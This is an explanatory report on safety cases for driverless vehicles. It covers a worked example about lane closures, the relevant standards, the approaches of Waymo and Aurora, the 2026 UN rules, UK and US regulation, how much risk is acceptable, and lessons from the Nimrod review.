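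| The planner keeps out of a closure that the car has recognised | Simulated conflicts, such as a truck drifting towards the car beside a row of cones; a run-time monitor that blocks paths between cones | A run in which the car drives between cones to avoid another hazard |
| A car that enters anyway slows down and leaves without endangering workers | Track trials and drills with remote assistants | A car that does not recognise where it is, so it neither slows nor requests help |
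| The other claims stay true after each update | The same tests on every new version; reports from the road | A test score that falls, or any entry into a closed lane |

If the map covers 95% of closures, the cars encounter 500 unlisted ones a month, or 6,000 a year. They are allowed to enter at most one of those 6,000. By the zero-failure bound, the developer would need about 18,000 tests without an entry to show that the cars meet this limit. With 1,500 successful track tests, it can rule out only failure rates above one in 500, and that rate would mean 12 entries a year.

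The developer could run more tests, claim less or keep the cars off freeways where the map is poor. Simulation could supply thousands of extra tests of the planner, but it is weaker evidence that the cameras will recognise real cones.

The branches also affect each other. Closures missing from the map are often emergencies, with few cones and no advance signs, so they are probably harder to recognise than average. If all 1,500 track tests used neat rows of cones, they support the second sub-claim only for closures that the first sub-claim mostly covers already. An engineer who checked each branch separately could easily overlook this. The case should record this doubt, with a named person responsible for resolving it and a restriction on the fleet until then.

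In its June 2026 freeway recall, Waymo reported that its software sometimes failed to recognise construction zones and sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. These faults would defeat the second and third sub-claims of such a case. The later incursion at Burlingame would have defeated any claim that the June software had solved the problem.

### What the standards require

No single standard covers every branch of this case. The main documents deal with different reasons why a car might drive into the closure.

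| Document | Subject | Example from the worked case |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electrical and electronic systems | A camera cable comes loose |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards that arise without a fault | The camera works, but low sun hides the cones |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components in road vehicles | The training images include few closures at night |
| AMLAS | An argument for a learned component | The developer cannot explain why its test images represent real roads |
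| UL 4600 | The whole safety case | Nobody is responsible for keeping the closure map up to date |

ISO 26262, first published in 2011, is the oldest of these. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could control it. The rating sets how strict the development process must be, from level A to level D. At level D, the target for random hardware failures that could cause a given hazard is less than one per 100 million hours. The standard sets no comparable rate for software errors, because software doesn't wear out. A driverless car cannot get a lower rating by relying on a driver to control the hazard.

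Many of the failures found in crash investigations involved no broken part, so ISO 26262 alone would not have covered them. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards from the limits of a design that is working as intended, and from foreseeable misuse. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer must make the known hazardous scenarios safe enough and search for the unknown ones. The developer cannot prove that it has found them all, so it has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptably small.

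ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends both documents to AI components, including their training and test data. ISO can issue a PAS, or publicly available specification, faster than a full standard and with less agreement.

AMLAS, a free method that researchers at York published in 2021, is more specific about how to build the argument. It has six stages:

1. Define what the learned component does and how it could contribute to a hazard.
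2. Turn the vehicle's safety requirements into measurable requirements for the component, such as recognising a row of three cones from 100 metres in 99.8% of cases.
3. Show that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. Justify how engineers trained and selected the model.
5. Test the model on data that its developers did not use.
6. Show that it still meets the requirements inside the vehicle, on the real computer and with the real cameras.

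The second stage is the hardest for an end-to-end network, which may have no separate part that recognises cones. Engineers could then set requirements only for what the whole car does.

Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600, which was first published in 2020 and covers everything from sensors to maintenance and passenger behaviour. The standard has long lists of topics, and a developer must address each one or explain why it doesn't apply, which makes it harder to leave out an awkward subject. It also requires independent assessment and measurements that would reveal a false claim after deployment. But it sets no acceptable crash rate, so a developer can follow it and still choose a weak top claim, although readers of the safety case should at least be able to see that choice.

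### What Waymo and Aurora have published

Waymo has published its method for building a safety case, but not the complete case with its evidence. *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, by Favarò and colleagues at Waymo, explained the method in 2023. The top claim is that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Waymo sorts hazards into three layers, which are the design of the vehicle and its equipment (such as a gap between two sensors), the way the car drives (such as passing too close to a cyclist), and the running of the service (such as a car stalling at a junction).

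An acceptance criterion is a condition the system must meet before the company approves it. Waymo uses several because one average can hide a problem. It considers single events as well as totals, severe and minor harm, and whether the car started a conflict or responded to someone else's mistake. A second Waymo paper, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, set out a dozen criteria for approving a software release in 2025. They include cybersecurity, predicted collision risk, obedience to traffic rules and behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists.

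Suppose a release would cut predicted injury crashes from 100 to 80 but raise those involving cyclists from five to eight. It would pass a test of the total but could fail a separate test for cyclists. Using separate tests is better than using a single score, but Waymo doesn't publish its thresholds, so an outsider can't tell how large an increase for cyclists would stop a release. Good criteria also work only if the tests behind them are thorough. Waymo's release process presumably covered the software with the school bus fault and did not catch it.

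The truck developer Aurora published the outline of its safety case in 2021. Its top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads, and five sub-claims support it. The vehicle must drive proficiently when everything works, fail safely when something breaks, improve continuously, withstand misuse and unavoidable events, and come from a trustworthy company. Trustworthiness is an unusual claim in an engineering argument, but the Tempe investigation supports including it, since Uber's weak oversight of its drivers contributed to that death.

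In April 2025, Aurora declared its safety case complete for driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston, and it began the service soon afterwards. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of Paccar, which made the trucks. Paccar had access to the truck and its own liability to consider, and it did not find Aurora's argument sufficient because it was concerned about prototype parts in the vehicle. Aurora maintained that its system did not need the observer to operate safely.

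### The UN rules of June 2026

The safety case became central to international vehicle regulation under rules that a UN forum adopted on 24 June 2026. The rules come in two similar texts because countries belong to two different treaties. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 suits countries such as the US, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that require an authority to approve a vehicle type before it can be sold, and that recognise each other's approvals.

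The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* describes the main requirements, based on the January draft:

- **Safety management system:** The manufacturer must manage safety from development to the end of service, with regular internal and external audits.
- **Safety case:** It must present claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk within its operating conditions.
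- **Testing:** It must combine simulation, track tests and road tests, and show that the simulation is credible. The authority can require more tests.
- **Monitoring in service:** It must investigate safety problems on the road, report them and use what it learns.
- **Data recording:** The vehicle must store safety-related data that investigators can retrieve in a standard format.

The rules include some driving requirements, such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", but set no numerical thresholds for safety performance. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026), a page in a database of vehicle rules, records a Japanese official's explanation that the drafts rely more on management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests. This approach is reasonable for a task without a complete specification. But two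 authorities could reach different decisions on the same safety case, and under the treaty for Regulation No. 185 other countries would normally have to accept the more lenient decision.

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. UN News expected it to take effect in about a month, but the treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) gives governments six months from 30 July to object. The regulation fails if more than a fifth of the treaty's members object; otherwise it takes effect at the end of January 2027. The US joined China, Japan and Europe in voting for the rules. China told an earlier meeting that its own regulation would build on the draft with more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

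Officials are still working out how to apply the texts, and a guidance document went to the forum's November session. Draft explanations from the spring, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, cover questions that also arise in the worked case. Under these drafts, a manufacturer can consider the operating environment, the skills involved, the types of scenario and the traffic rules to show that its tests cover enough situations, but none of these is sufficient alone. The authority can run confirmatory tests inside, at the edge of or outside the operating conditions. If the system helps cause a collision during testing, the manufacturer must find the cause and show that it has dealt with it before approval.

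Remote assistance is one of the larger gaps. The group that drafted the rules listed it among the subjects that the first version does not address, although a remote assistant's wrong answer sent a Waymo past a stopped school bus in Austin. A British paper from September 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs also summarises, found that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching provision for assessing them. Japan has proposed reviewing end-to-end networks separately because investigators may be unable to reproduce their decisions or trace the cause of a crash. In the worked case, an engineer could find out that a modular system had missed the cones, but might not be able to find this out for an end-to-end system.

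In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, welcomed the rules as the start of a framework but warned against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles for self-driving vehicles. The principles must aim to make British roads safer overall than they would be without the vehicles, and to make the vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The UN rules use almost the same phrase. Gardner (2026), a lawyer at the firm Shoosmiths, expects Britain to use the UN rules for technical approval but keep its own system for authorising vehicles, licensing operators and supervising them on the road. The government still has to write much of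 the detailed law.

A careful and competent driver is a higher standard than the human average, which includes drunk and distracted drivers. Suppose drunk and distracted drivers do 10% of all driving and cause half of all crashes. The rest crash at about 56% of the average rate (0.5/0.9). A fleet with a crash rate 30% below average would be safer than human drivers as a whole, but its rate would have to be about 44% below average to match the careful ones.

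Nobody knows the real figures. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, told NHTSA that comparing a system with a hypothetical driver is insufficient without objective ways to measure the comparison. The phrase "careful and competent driver" is easier to apply to a single event. Such a driver doesn't pass a school bus while children are getting off, so a vehicle that does so falls short of the standard, even if its fleet has a good average. British law already holds people to a similar standard by making it an offence to drive below the level expected of a competent and careful driver.

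The Act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information or give false information when it seeks authorisation. This matters in a system based on safety cases because the company holds nearly all the evidence.

### The US federal position

US manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA investigates problems afterwards. None of those standards yet covers how well an automated system drives. NHTSA began work on one in March 2026, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). By law, the standard's requirements must be objective, and the manufacturer must be able to tell from the test whether a vehicle complies.

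NHTSA plans to identify "behavioral competencies" and measure them with tests, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants to finish before President Trump's term ends. Objective tests are useful because anyone can repeat them and a company can't argue away a failure, but they cover only what the tester thought of. For example, a test that ended once a car had stopped for a school bus could have missed the fault in Waymo's cars.

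The US voted for global rules built around a safety case while writing a very different domestic standard. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says that countries are expected to start incorporating all or part of a regulation after its adoption, or to explain why they can't. Sidley thinks the US will almost certainly not copy the text into its own law. NHTSA is also preparing voluntary guidance that may include a chapter on safety cases, and will take comments until at least July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

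Meanwhile, the agency relies heavily on crash reports. It received reports of 517 crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving driver assistance between June and the end of 2025. Its follow-up with companies contributed to seven investigations and prompted seven recalls by July 2026. This process can correct faults only after the cars are on the road.

Two bills would have gone further:

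| | SELF DRIVE Act | BUILD America 250 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Vehicles with automated driving systems | Commercial trucks and buses |
| Safety case | One for each version of the system, available to NHTSA on request | Must show that the vehicle is at least as safe as a human-driven one |
| Approval before use | None; the manufacturer certifies the case | The government would write the standard within two years |
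| Other provisions | Quarterly mileage reports for at least five years | Remote drivers' monitoring time counts as driving time |

Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* describes the first bill, and *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) describes the second. Despite the latter title, only a House committee had approved the truck bill, by 62 votes to 2. By November, Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, was urging the next Congress to abandon it.

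Sidley points out that the SELF DRIVE Act describes the required skills in words such as "appropriately" and "sufficient", which are hard to reconcile with the legal requirement for objective standards. The bill would also stop states from banning sales of a system if its manufacturer has a compliant safety case, though Sidley thinks states might still be able to revoke an operating licence. This distinction would matter in a case like California's freeway ban, because a state that lost such powers would depend on a federal agency that had not approved the safety case in advance. Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, expressed "grave concerns" about the bill's assertion of federal authority.

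### How safe is safe enough

All of these rules leave open how much risk is reasonable. In *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves argued for releasing automated cars once they are somewhat safer than the average driver. They simulated hundreds of futures to compare releasing the cars when they are 10% safer with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Over the long run, waiting never saved a significant number of lives, and in some futures it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

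If automated cars had done a tenth of US driving in 2025 and been 10% safer than average, they would have prevented about 370 of that year's 36,640 deaths. At that rate, a five-year delay would mean about 1,800 more deaths. Early release would save hundreds of thousands of lives only if the cars spread widely and kept improving, and if releasing them early made those improvements come sooner. It plausibly would, since cars in service meet more rare situations. But a developer can also learn from cars with test drivers aboard, and a bad crash can set back a company, as it did Cruise in 2023, or a whole industry.

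The 10% rule is also hard to apply, because a developer would need billions of miles of driving to measure a 10% reduction in deaths before release. It has to predict the reduction from tests and less severe crashes instead. If the prediction is too high, the developer may release a car that is more dangerous than the average driver, so the rule needs a wider margin than 10%.

In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen argue that reducing total harm is not enough. Among other conditions, automated vehicles must also avoid driving negligently and must not shift risk onto vulnerable groups. In related work, they argue that a company should answer for its computer driver's negligence much as a person would for their own.

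To see how risk can be transferred, suppose human drivers in a city kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians over some period, and an automated fleet would kill 40 and 30. Total deaths would fall by 30%, but pedestrians, who never chose to use the service, would be 50% more likely to die. The overall figure would not show that increase. IIHS's comparison, for instance, could not establish whether cyclists had shared in the overall reduction in Waymo's crashes.

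A person with 30 years of safe driving still gets a ticket for passing a stopped school bus, and Koopman and Widen see no reason to excuse a machine's negligence because its average safety record is good. Accountability also matters because, if victims had to prove a defect hidden in a neural network, most could not afford the experts, and the company would have less incentive to prevent the next crash.

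A defender of early release could object that every added condition delays a benefit, and that people die during the delay. This is a strong objection to keeping a safer fleet off the road until it is perfect, but a much weaker one to conditions that a company can meet by limiting its service. For example, Waymo could have kept its cars away from Austin's schools at pick-up time, as the school district asked, and continued almost all its other trips. Making a company liable for negligence also needn't delay anything.

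Being safer than average is therefore best treated as a minimum, with separate checks for vulnerable groups and for plainly negligent acts. Each would be its own sub-claim in a safety case. Public opinion also leans towards a stricter standard. In a December 2024 Consumer Reports survey, 68% of US adults wanted stricter safety standards for automated vehicles than for ordinary ones, and 3% wanted less strict ones.

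### The Nimrod and the paper exercise

The best-known warning about safety cases comes from military aviation. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Leaking fuel had probably reached a hot air duct. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the aircraft, and the Ministry of Defence had accepted it.

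The Nimrod Review, an independent review led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, reported in 2009 and called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who prepared it assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because the type had flown for over 30 years, so they treated the work as a paper exercise. When BAE Systems handed over the case, it had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified", and it did not make this clear to its customer. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the sign-off without checking the work properly. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the deaths.

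The Nimrod safety case failed because people did it badly, so it doesn't prove that safety cases can't work. But it shows that they can do harm, since it gave managers a reason to stop looking for hazards. The same could happen with driverless cars. A company with 200 million good miles may find it hard to take a list of theoretical hazards seriously, even though few of those miles may have included any of the rare situations on the list.

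Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued that the safety case format encourages confirmation bias. Engineers who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and may explain away evidence that it isn't. In the worked case, suppose the car misses five closures in 1,500 tests, so its true miss rate is probably about one in 300. The engineers might decide that somebody had placed the cones wrongly in all five tests and discard them. Each exclusion might look reasonable by itself, but the remaining tests would contain no misses and would appear to rule out a miss rate above one in 500.

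Self-certification makes this worse, because the people who judge the argument work for the company that will profit from it. Consumer Reports warned that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". *Highway bill offers big boost to autonomous trucking* (Marquette, 2026) quotes an advocate for small trucking firms who had a similar worry about the truck bill: "We don't really trust the AV manufacturers". Even existing equipment standards cause disputes. Bode, of the news site Techdirt, wrote in September 2026 that NHTSA was investigating whether Tesla had deployed its Cybercab in Austin without following them.

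Confidentiality also limits outside checks. Companies have legitimate secrets, such as the design of a sensor or how an attacker might interfere with it, but outsiders who can't read the safety case can't find hazards it leaves out. Cruise omitted from a report to federal investigators that its car had dragged a pedestrian, so regulators can't assume they will receive the most damaging evidence either.

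### Making the argument harder to fool

Independent assessment is the obvious alternative to self-certification, but the assessor needs access to the raw evidence, enough time to examine it and no financial reason to approve it. The Nimrod, which had an independent adviser, shows that independence on paper is not enough. The UN rules come closer to meeting these conditions than current US law, because they let an authority audit the manufacturer and run its own tests. According to Waymo, the German testing company TÜV SÜD audited its safety case programme in 2025. The audit is useful evidence about the process, but it doesn't show the public whether the thresholds are strict enough.

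A few surprise tests can reveal that a system fails often, but they can't show that it fails rarely enough to be safe. Suppose an assessor sets up 50 closures that the developer has never seen. If the car misses one in 50, the assessor has a 64% chance of seeing at least one miss. If it misses one in 500, the chance is less than 10%. Assessors should therefore spend much of their time examining how the developer collected its own, larger body of evidence, including the tests it discarded.

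Because of confirmation bias, a safety case needs explicit counter-arguments. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who study how to assure critical software, build these into an approach called Assurance 2.0. Engineers must look for counter-arguments, called defeaters, and record how they resolved each one. The company can also assign a separate team to try to defeat the case. For the closed lanes, that team might use knocked-over cones, a police car in place of a sign, or a worker waving traffic through. The company should judge the team by the faults it finds, because a team that gets credit for finishing on time will find fewer.

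Haddon-Cave suggested renaming safety cases "risk cases" to remind people to look for risks. He also wanted them to be short and easy to understand, so that the people running the aircraft would use them. A short, clear case is difficult to write for a car with millions of lines of code, but a company could publish a summary of its main claims, thresholds and unresolved doubts without revealing its designs.

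A safety case also needs to change when the evidence does, and the developer can decide in advance which events will reopen it. In the worked case, the claim is less than one entry a year. If there are two in the first three months, the claim is probably wrong, because a fleet that met it would have less than a 3% chance of having that many. The developer should then take the cars off the freeway at once and keep them off while it looks for the cause. Waymo, by contrast, kept its cars in service while it fixed the school bus fault.

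Waiting for crashes or illegal manoeuvres means waiting for people to face danger, so developers also track near misses. The European Commission tested indicators of this kind on a US set of recorded driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs. Following distance scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, which means it would rank a crash as riskier than an ordinary stretch of driving about 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

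Suppose an alarm detects 80% of crashes and goes off in 20% of ordinary stretches. If one stretch in 10,000 contains a crash, there are about 2,500 false alarms for each real one. The alarm is not accurate enough to judge single events, but it can still be used to follow a trend, and a sudden rise in alarms after an update would be a useful warning.

Updates are the hardest part of keeping a safety case current. The SELF DRIVE Act would require a safety case for each version of the system, which could mean a new one every few weeks. The Netherlands has proposed that UN regulators assess how a company manages its AI instead of approving each new model separately. This would save a great deal of repeated work, and it is reasonable if the company reruns all of its important tests. Rechecking only the parts of the case that engineers expect an update to affect would be risky, since Waymo's school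 bus fault was an unintended effect of an update.
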